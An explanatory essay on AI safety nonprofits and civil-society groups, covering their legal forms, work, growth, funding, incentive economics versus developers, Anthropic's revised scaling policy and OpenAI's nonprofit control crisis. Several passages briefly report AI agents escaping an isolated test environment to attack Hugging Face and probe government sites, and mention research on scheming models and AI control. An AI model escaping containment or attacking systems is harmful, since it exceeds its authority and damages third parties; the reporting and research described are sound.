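# Nonprofit and Civil-Society Organisations in AI Safety: What They Do and Why Their Incentives Differ from Industry's

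## What nonprofit and civil-society groups in AI safety are

AI safety is the study and prevention of serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. The companies that build AI do much of this work on their own products. A few government bodies do some, and charities, research institutes, campaign groups and rights organisations do the rest. These outside groups disagree about much, including which harms matter most, but they all ask what should happen if somebody builds AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and who gets to decide.

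A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners or managers. Lawyers and economists call this defining rule the nondistribution constraint. A nonprofit can still charge fees, build reserves and pay well. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, was offering salaries of up to $503,000 in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

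Civil society is a looser term for organised groups outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer groups and campaigns, and its boundaries are unclear. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists about thirty civil-society reviewers separately from the industry ones. Most are think tanks and institutes, but one is NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software companies. Trade associations are usually nonprofits too, so whose interests a group serves can't be determined from either label.

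Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. There are few of them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a frontier safety policy in 2025, in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Many evaluators are nonprofits, but companies and government agencies also do this work.

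### Legal forms

American nonprofits are classified by the paragraph of the tax code that exempts them. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. It pays no federal income tax on income from its mission, and donors can deduct their gifts, which makes it the usual recipient of large philanthropic grants. In exchange, it may not support or oppose any candidate for public office, and it may lobby only if lobbying is no "substantial part" of what it does. Lobbying here means urging legislators or the public to back or reject particular legislation.

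Since the statute does not define "substantial", many charities opt into a different test, in section 501(h), which sets a dollar limit on lobbying. The annual limit is 20% of the first $500,000 a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, and it cannot exceed $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, and one that spends $17 million reaches the maximum. At most a quarter of the charity's limit may go on appeals to the general public.

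Much of what charities can do to influence policy falls outside the definition of lobbying. Their staff may publish a balanced analysis of a bill, testify when a legislative committee invites them in writing, or comment on a regulator's draft rules.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, also pays no federal income tax on income from its mission, but its donors get no charitable deduction. It can lobby for its purpose without limit, and it can take part in elections if that is not its primary activity. Groups that want both sets of advantages run two organisations with separate accounts. Public Citizen, the consumer group that Ralph Nader started in 1971, pairs a (c)(4) with a charitable foundation. The Center for AI Safety, a charity, has a (c)(4) sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

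Some groups have no tax exemption of their own and rely on fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives a project's donations and takes legal responsibility for it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) names the think tank Rethink Priorities as its sponsor and is accountable to that charity's board. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, began with the same sponsor, as its founders said in *Announcing Epoch*. It has since become a 501(c)(3) itself, according to Epoch AI's *Our Funding*.

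Sponsored projects can also leave the nonprofit sector. In January 2026 the evaluator Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company that can pay shareholders but whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Apollo expected demand for its testing to outgrow what a nonprofit could supply, and it wanted to sell tools for monitoring AI agents. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuation firm, and raised money from investors. It also reserved a board seat, with a second to follow if the board grows, for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. These safeguards are real, but Apollo designed them itself, and the nondistribution constraint no longer binds the organisation that does the testing.

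Ought, a charity that researched how AI could support good reasoning, made a similar move before Apollo, transferring its technology and most of its staff to a public benefit corporation called Elicit in 2023. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a contractor's notes from a census of the field, reports that Elicit later raised $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, and the contractor wonders how Ought's donors feel about it. OpenAI, the largest organisation in this category, also started as a nonprofit. In Taylor (2025), *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, its chairman described the plan for that nonprofit to control a public benefit corporation and own a stake in it.

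These groups depend on a legal system that lets private donors fund independent critics. China's charity law puts charitable work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes independent safety groups there as having "basically no money". The groups with the most money and public attention are mostly American and British, partly because of differences between countries in law and donors, as well as in how much people worry about AI.

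### What the groups do

Technical research is the oldest line of work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, spent most of its history on the mathematics of how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In recent years it has shifted to arguing publicly that nobody should build such a system yet. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes the nonprofit's work on "AI control", the design of safeguards meant to hold even if a model is deliberately working against its developer.

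Evaluators measure what models can do and how they behave. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims their developers did not give them.

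Epoch AI produces forecasts and data about AI. Its researchers track the computing power used to train new models, the models' benchmark scores, and the data centres under construction. People on all sides of the AI debate use its data.

Policy researchers work on what governments and companies should do. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which developed at Oxford University and is now independent, researches regulation, company practice and international agreements. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, studies what existing law permits or requires and how new law might be drafted.

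Campaigners try to change what the public and politicians want. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. That same year, the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of leading AI companies. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies legislators to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands, organises volunteers and street protests.

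Rights and consumer groups come from another tradition and mostly start with harms that people already suffer. The AI Now Institute, formerly part of New York University, writes about the concentration of power in large technology companies. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity, set up and houses the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects people in areas such as public services. Public Citizen has pressed for rules against AI-generated impersonations of politicians.

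The sorting is only a rough guide. The Center for AI Safety both campaigns and publishes technical research. METR measures AI capabilities, but it has also shaped policy more than most lobbyists have. Its staff prototyped the idea that developers should tie their safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers now have policies based on it.

### From one institute to a field

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two backers founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Within a few years Yudkowsky had decided that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute changed its plan.

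The field was very small for a decade, though it grew in the 2010s with help from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that directs money and careers according to their estimated benefit. The Future of Life Institute started in 2014. AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute followed later in the decade, with concerns closer to civil rights than to human extinction. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* reports a Center for Effective Altruism estimate that total spending on AI safety was still only about $9 million in 2017.

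Organisations that evaluate AI models emerged alongside large language models. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the team that became METR in 2022 inside a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR became a standalone nonprofit under its present name in December 2023. Epoch AI also dates from 2022, and Apollo Research from 2023. ControlAI and PauseAI started in 2023 too, in the months after ChatGPT made the subject widely familiar.

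The groups became prominent in 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident. Politicians' interest rose sharply. Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays his account of a Washington meeting with one representative that at least six members of Congress ended up attending. In October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that the movement's money had reached election campaigns.

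Public concern about AI is widespread, but it is less clear how strong it is. A poll in the same roundup found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, while the pollster David Shor ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters.

### Size beside the companies

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the best available headcount. It lists every organisation its author could find and estimates how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The total is about 1,100 people, up from 400 in 2022, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The method is crude, because the share is a guess where only some of an organisation's staff work on safety. The total also includes safety staff at Google DeepMind, so it does not count only people outside industry. It is probably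 too low, since readers pointed out groups that the post had missed.

Even a better method would have trouble counting these groups. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* describes a census that a contractor spent several weeks on in spring 2026 for the training programme MATS. The contractor kept finding the same people in senior posts at several organisations, often because they had funded those organisations. One fellowship programme spends perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort on AI. Many groups turned out to be little more than a website somebody had made in a burst of enthusiasm.

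Figures for individual organisations give a firmer sense of scale. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, had 34 and probably spent more than $20 million a year, by the census-taker's estimate. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research is funded by a $36 million grant. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists $22.7 million for general support from a single funder in October 2026. Grants like these can cover several years, so they are not annual budgets. Government testers are also fairly small. Mint's *AI oversight* puts funding at about £66 million a year for the UK's AI Security Institute and $10 million for its American equivalent.

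Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were on course for more than $720 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026). Even if all 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount earned METR's top salary, their combined pay would be about $550 million a year, which the four companies would spend in under seven hours. Capital spending pays for data centres that serve many purposes, so this comparison shows only the difference in scale, not how much the companies spend on safety. Using a rough estimate of company staffing, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

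### The question they share

Several frontier developers were founded on the idea that, if powerful AI is coming, one answer is to build it carefully. An Astral Codex Ten essay, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were OpenAI's best-known products, points out that people worried about AI safety helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument is that a careful team with a clear lead can take more time than one in a close race. A campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those most responsive to criticism, and would hand the lead to firms, or to a Chinese government, that care less about safety. Safety researchers would also lose access to models and the goodwill of other AI researchers if their movement became hostile to the companies.

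The same essay weakens this argument by conceding that OpenAI's creation probably started a race against DeepMind. If every careful team that enters makes the others hurry, the industry as a whole won't be careful, even if each company tries to be.

The second answer is therefore to slow AI development through regulation, common standards or agreements between states until safety research catches up. The essay treats China as the biggest obstacle, since American rules do not bind Chinese developers. People who work on policy question whether a treaty is really harder than the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe, and the essay concedes that it may not be.

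MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI go further and want to stop the development of AI systems much smarter than their makers. They argue that nobody knows how to control such a system, so even a careful developer would lose control of it, and it does not matter who leads. Their case depends heavily on how likely one thinks that loss of control is. It also requires a ban that governments could verify and enforce across borders.

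AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Public Citizen want to regulate present uses of AI first. Biased decisions, surveillance and concentrated corporate power already harm people, and rules against them can be written without first settling what superintelligence would do. People who expect powerful AI within a few years will object that this leaves the largest danger for last. Both sides can support the same law, such as a duty to disclose how a system was tested, and sometimes do.

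There is a separate dispute over who should decide. Building carefully leaves most decisions to the developers' executives and boards. The other three answers move them to legislatures, regulators or treaty bodies, which then need information that the developers hold. METR says it aims to provide evidence to the public, governments and companies, and Epoch AI presents its research as a basis for other people's decisions.

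## Why developers and nonprofits face different incentives

### A test that society wants and the firm skips

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who didn't make it. A factory that dumps waste into a river saves money, while the people downstream bear most of the damage. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) call AI safety "one giant negative externality", because a dangerous enough system would threaten everybody, not just the company that built it.

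Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer could spend an extra month testing a model before releasing it. The delay would cost the developer $2 billion by shrinking its lead over rivals, and the testing would cut the chance of a disaster by 0.5 percentage points. The disaster would cost society $1 trillion, but the developer can lose at most $200 billion, because that is all the company is worth. The test is therefore worth 0.5% of $200 billion, or $1 billion, to the developer. That is half what it costs, so the developer skips it. Society would want the test, because its value to society is 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion.

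In this example, a careful, well-informed developer can agree with the public on every probability and still disagree about the test. If testing costs $2 billion a month, it is worthwhile for the developer only if it cuts the risk by at least one percentage point, while a cut of 0.2 points is enough to make it worthwhile for society. The developer will therefore skip testing that cuts the risk by at least 0.2 points but less than one.

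The example is too simple in two ways. Part of the $2 billion is no loss to society, because the customers who leave the developer go to a rival. But delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the model, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein count AI's benefits to others as an externality too. If a month's delay cost those people more than $3 billion, skipping the test would be better for society too. Someone who thinks AI's benefits are enormous and its risks small can therefore accept the whole argument and still side with the developer.

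### What racing adds

A lead is worth $2 billion a month only because a competitor might take it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this competition affects safety when several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

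Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ. The team also runs an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway. With *n* equal teams, that is one case in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, they take full precautions.

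With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster.

Disaster becomes more likely when teams know how capable they or their rivals are. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks with safety. If they all know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety whenever a rival is close behind. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, either kind of knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%.

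These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The winner takes everything, so the model fits a contest for a decisive breakthrough better than a market that several firms can share. Skimping on safety also has to make a firm faster, and where μ is large the gain in speed is too small to be worth the risk. Finally, the model has no bystanders. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a disaster is equally bad for every firm in the model, and they race regardless. Racing is therefore a separate problem from the externality, and a developer can face both.

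The teams also choose only once, so they cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, drop that assumption. Their two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If that risk is low, they race, but if it is high, they hold back without government intervention, purely to protect their own profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

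The risk to developers themselves may have to be very high before it makes them cautious. In a simplified form of the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players either always develop safely or never do. Mutual caution becomes stable only when unsafe development carries about a 52% chance of ruining the player who chose it, and it becomes the only stable outcome above about 92%. Other payoffs would give other thresholds, but in this game even a moderate risk of ruining oneself does little to deter unsafe development.

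Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on information. They conclude that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased models can do, because a firm that cheats can build a long lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information adds to the danger, but in their model teams cannot respond to each other's moves. The difference matters for evaluators such as METR, because every developer can use their published measurements to see how far the others have got. Those measurements could speed up a race or make a truce possible, depending on whether the companies are able and willing to slow down in response.

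Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the contest from that of the externality. He models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits how much computing power each may devote to making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance is 4%. The contest accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk and the externality for the rest. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's share falls to 44%.

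Those percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and shouldn't be read as forecasts. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies race as fast as the scenario requires. He also leaves out harm to anyone except the companies, so the only externality in his model is the harm they impose on each other. More usefully, he finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the world gets much less safety than if the same rule bound every company.

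### What the nonprofit form changes

A nonprofit has no owners waiting for a payout, and two economic theories explain why that could matter.

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann explained one reason for the difference in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Some buyers cannot judge what they have paid for. A donor who pays for food for strangers abroad doesn't see whether it arrives, and a family choosing a nursing home isn't there at night to see the care. The owner of an ordinary firm could deliver less than promised and keep the difference. The managers of a nonprofit can't pay themselves that difference as profit, so they have less reason to cheat, and people who know this prefer to deal with nonprofits.

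AI safety fits this description well, since neither the public nor most legislators can check whether a model is safe. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 researchers in AI safety and ethics. One, a policy manager at a nonprofit, complained that much of the evidence comes from companies with a business incentive to make their models look robust. The manager added that people accept this evidence because they assume the companies have the best scientists. The manager is hardly neutral, as a nonprofit employee, but Hansmann's theory predicts the same worry.

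The economist Burton Weisbrod offered the other theory in the 1970s. It concerns public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they paid. Markets supply too few of them, because each person would rather let others pay. Governments fill part of the gap, but they tend to supply what a typical voter wants. People who want more pay for it themselves through nonprofits.

A published method for catching a deceptive model is a public good, because every developer can use it, and so can others who protect the public. The typical voter would probably not pay much for it, since AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Many of the people a catastrophe would hurt live in other countries or are not yet born, so they have no vote on the budget. A minority who worry a great deal about AI therefore pay for research that neither the market nor the government would fund.

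Hansmann's theory explains why people trust nonprofits, but that trust may not always be deserved, because managers can still spend a surplus on high salaries, comfortable offices or prestige for themselves. Weisbrod's theory also has a gap, because donors fund what they want, which may not be what the public most needs.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain that American corporate law, above all in Delaware, favours shareholders' returns when safety and profit conflict, but courts give managers a lot of room to weigh social risks. The pressure to put profit ahead of safety comes mostly from investors and habit rather than from the law. A nonprofit board does not face that pressure, so it is free to put safety first. But it usually chooses its own successors, and no shareholders can vote it out or sue it, so it can also be lazy or wrong for years.

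### Which safety work companies will do anyway

Much safety work improves the product, unlike the extra testing in the invented example, so companies have good reason to pay for it.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment as getting an AI system to act as its developer intends. An aligned chatbot is both safer and easier to sell. The paper therefore advises governments and foundations to favour projects that reduce large risks a lot relative to how much they improve the product. Otherwise, public or charitable money may pay for work that a company would have done anyway.

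Companies will also spend money to avoid scandal. Guest and colleagues recount that OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible. A tester posing as an anti-AI radical got that early version to suggest assassinating leaders of the field, by name. Without a law to compel it, OpenAI trained the model further to refuse such requests and released only the later version.

An AI developer may spend too little on preventing even ordinary mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice hurts the agency that uses it, so competition pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of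 the benefit. The paper covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophes, where the developer would capture an even smaller share of the benefit.

Safety research inside a developer also has to compete with other work for computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a hypothetical company that uses 50% of its computing power to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. Whatever the actual shares, giving safety more computing power means serving fewer customers or slowing progress on capabilities.

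Putting these pieces together gives a rough prediction for each kind of work.

| Safety work | What the developer gains | Will it do the work unprompted? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting models to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing answers | A better product | Yes |
| Blocking obvious misuse | Fewer scandals, lawsuits and new rules | Mostly |
| Methods that any rival can copy | An advantage that rivals share | Too little |
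| Tests that may show a release should wait | Bad news that is expensive to act on | Only while the remedy is cheap |
| Studying whether to build a system at all, and who should decide | Nothing, or a threat to the business | Hardly |

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, an undated essay by a funder, gives a more technical list of what companies neglect, including the theory of alignment, the training of newcomers, and mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network's internal parts do) on small models. The funder pays for this kind of work, so it has an interest in calling the work neglected. Parts of the list are also out of date. Anthropic now plans to use mechanistic interpretability when it checks how its own models behave. The essay itself mentions that companies have adopted methods that outsiders explored first, and an outside group whose methods are adopted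 should expect to move on to something else.

Making a model somewhat safer can also do harm, if it persuades the developer to release a model that is still too risky for society. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion and bring nobody else any benefit. With an 8% risk of the trillion-dollar disaster, the developer expects to lose 8% of its $200 billion, or $16 billion, and keeps the model off the market. Researchers then cut the risk to 3%. The developer now expects to lose only $6 billion and releases the model. Society expects to lose $30 billion for a gain of $10 billion, so the research has left it worse off. To avoid this, somebody other than the developer has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

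### Anthropic's rewritten promise

Anthropic provides the clearest test of the race argument, because it made a promise that could put it behind its rivals without waiting for them to do the same. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it reached the next level without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

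The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the promise. Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem", writing that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will follow the second, more ambitious list only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

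This is very close to what the race model predicts, and it came from a company founded by people worried about AI safety. But it is imperfect evidence for the model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced a situation where it had to pause while others went ahead, and a company that wants to keep going for other reasons also has a strong incentive to blame its competitors.

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post that introduced the new policy. It wrote that its capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that it was high. Anthropic also wrote that Washington had lost interest in safety rules, and that a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. The post cites a RAND report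 which found that the strongest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

The commitments Anthropic kept fit the externality argument better than the one it dropped. It already had safeguards against the less sophisticated makers of chemical and biological weapons, put in place at what it called reasonable cost, and it promised to maintain or improve them. It dropped the commitment that could have made it lose the lead. It also took on new duties, including a risk report every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports. These burden the company less than a pause would, but they give outsiders more information.

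The old promise may also have been weaker than it sounded, because a company can revise rules it wrote itself. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone inside Anthropic but not on its behalf, notes that the company could always change the policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. By the end of May, Anthropic had issued three further versions.

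Competing developers sometimes copy each other's good behaviour instead of racing to the bottom, at least while this does them little commercial harm. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones.

### Pauses, reputation, liability and conviction

Several months after the rewrite, the developers did pause. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused training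 its latest models again, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. It then shelved a release planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

Some developers have paused without their rivals, but these pauses followed break-ins, escapes or failed tests, when the danger was visible and the companies themselves had a lot to lose. In the invented example, a developer will accept a month's delay once it expects the delay to cut the risk by one percentage point, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face could easily convince it of this. The pauses show that companies react to large, obvious risks, but not that they would accept a month's delay to remove a smaller risk that only their own researchers can see.

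Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a joint slowdown in September, and that the heads of several rivals soon voiced support. This is consistent with the race model, in which each team would prefer a safer race but none wants to slow down alone. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

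Concern for their reputation can give companies a reason to be careful, even without any agreement. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that ignores safety may be exposed, and customers then refuse its product. Evaluators, journalists and campaigners make exposure more likely, which strengthens the incentive companies already have to be careful. This incentive works best for failures that customers can recognise and worst for dangers that nobody notices until it is too late.

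Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. To make the developer in the example run its test, a court would need to be able to take $400 billion from it after a disaster, since 0.5% of $400 billion equals the test's $2 billion cost, but the company has only $200 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it gets worse as the harm grows. Liability can do a good deal to prevent bad medical advice but very little to prevent a catastrophe, unless the law requires insurance or makes companies pay for risky conduct before anything goes wrong.

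Staff conviction is harder to measure. Many people at the leading developers took their jobs because they fear what AI could do, and they can argue, leak or resign. Even partial concern for others could be enough to affect a decision. An executive who gave other people's losses a quarter of the weight of the company's own would count the disaster as a $400 billion loss and break even on the test. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that restraint is easier to sustain if firms care at all about the harm to society.

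Conviction can also weaken safety. In the race model's terms, an executive who believes that a rival would handle powerful AI disastrously has very high enmity, which makes teams cut corners on safety. People at more than one company sincerely believe they have to win because the others are careless, and this belief affects safety in much the same way as greed does.

### How nonprofits' own incentives mislead them

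A nonprofit that recommends a month's delay does not bear the cost. Suppose the extra month of testing would cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so that it was worth $1 billion to society but cost $2 billion. Society should then skip it. But a safety group loses nothing if the developer runs the test anyway, and it will look foolish if it advises against the test and the disaster happens. Critics can therefore ignore part of the harm from moving too slowly, just as companies ignore part of the harm from moving too fast. McDonnell and Rozenshtein similarly worry that nonprofits that develop AI themselves might be too cautious and delay large benefits.

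Nonprofits also need to survive, which gives them reason to please the donors who pay their salaries and gives evaluators reason not to offend the companies whose models they need to test. Both pressures can influence their work without anyone giving an order, because people learn which projects attract money and which reports get them invited back.

Attention distorts nonprofits' work in a less obvious way, because alarming results bring press coverage, donors and meetings with legislators, while reassuring ones bring very little. Suppose 20 groups run independent tests on the same harmless model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. If only the alarm makes the news, the public will hear that the model is dangerous, even though every group did honest work and 19 of them may have found nothing. This could easily happen with the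 biology tests that Anthropic found so hard to interpret. Groups can reduce the distortion by announcing their tests in advance and publishing reassuring results too, but it is hard to raise money for those results.

The deepest problem may be a group's founding belief. An organisation whose founders thought AI could kill everyone will hire people who agree, and evidence that the danger is small would threaten their jobs as well as their opinions. The same applies to a rights group whose founders thought that talk of extinction distracted from present harms. Either group may be right, but both are poorly placed to discover if they are wrong. MIRI's early turn against hastening AI shows that such groups can change their minds, but MIRI was tiny then, with few staff and donors to disappoint.

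If nonprofits differed in their founders, donors and methods, their mistakes might partly cancel out. But Bo and colleagues cite scholars who argue that AI safety's ties to effective altruism have made it ideologically uniform, and that this uniformity shuts out other voices. In their survey of 93 researchers, most of them academics, the technical specialists collaborated across disciplines less than anyone else. The overlap in senior posts found by the MATS census also suggests a lack of diversity. Groups with the same donors and training will probably share the same blind spots, and adding another similar group won't correct them.

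## What happened when a nonprofit controlled OpenAI

OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of whether a nonprofit can restrain a frontier developer from inside. From 2019 to 2025, a charity's board controlled the fast-growing company and had no duty to make money for its investors.

### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in Delaware in 2015. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Elon Musk, one of the founders, gave $38 million. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) recounts that in early 2018 he proposed to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging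 OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year.

OpenAI had hoped to fund its research through donations, but as McDonnell and Rozenshtein explain, it didn't raise enough. Frontier AI requires a great deal of computing power and researchers whom rival companies can pay partly in shares. A charity cannot sell shares in itself, because the nondistribution constraint bars it from paying profits to shareholders.

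In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in which investors and staff could hold stakes. OpenAI capped the return on each investment, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept final authority over the subsidiary, so on paper it could decline to sell a product, however valuable. OpenAI also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had no rights to AGI technology.

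The cap changed incentives less than it might seem. It reduced investors' gains only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and an investor far below the cap cares about the next dollar as much as any other shareholder. The same was true of employees with equity, and the board could not run the company without them.

### Five days in November 2023

In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in him. Investors then valued the company at more than $80 billion. Microsoft quickly hired Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft. Five days after the dismissal, the board took Altman back. Time attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

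| Party | Formal power | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's board | Could appoint and dismiss the chief executive | Could not make staff stay or investors keep paying |
| Microsoft | Had no seat on the board | Could hire Altman and offer his colleagues jobs |
| Venture capitalists | Could not vote directors out | Could refuse to put in more money |
| Staff with equity | Could not vote directors out | Could leave, and would lose money if the company collapsed |

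The board had all the formal power it needed but could not use it. If it had refused to reinstate Altman, many of the best researchers would probably have followed him to Microsoft, as McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected. They would then have done the same work at an ordinary company that no nonprofit controlled, and the board would have kept control of what was left of OpenAI but not of the technology.

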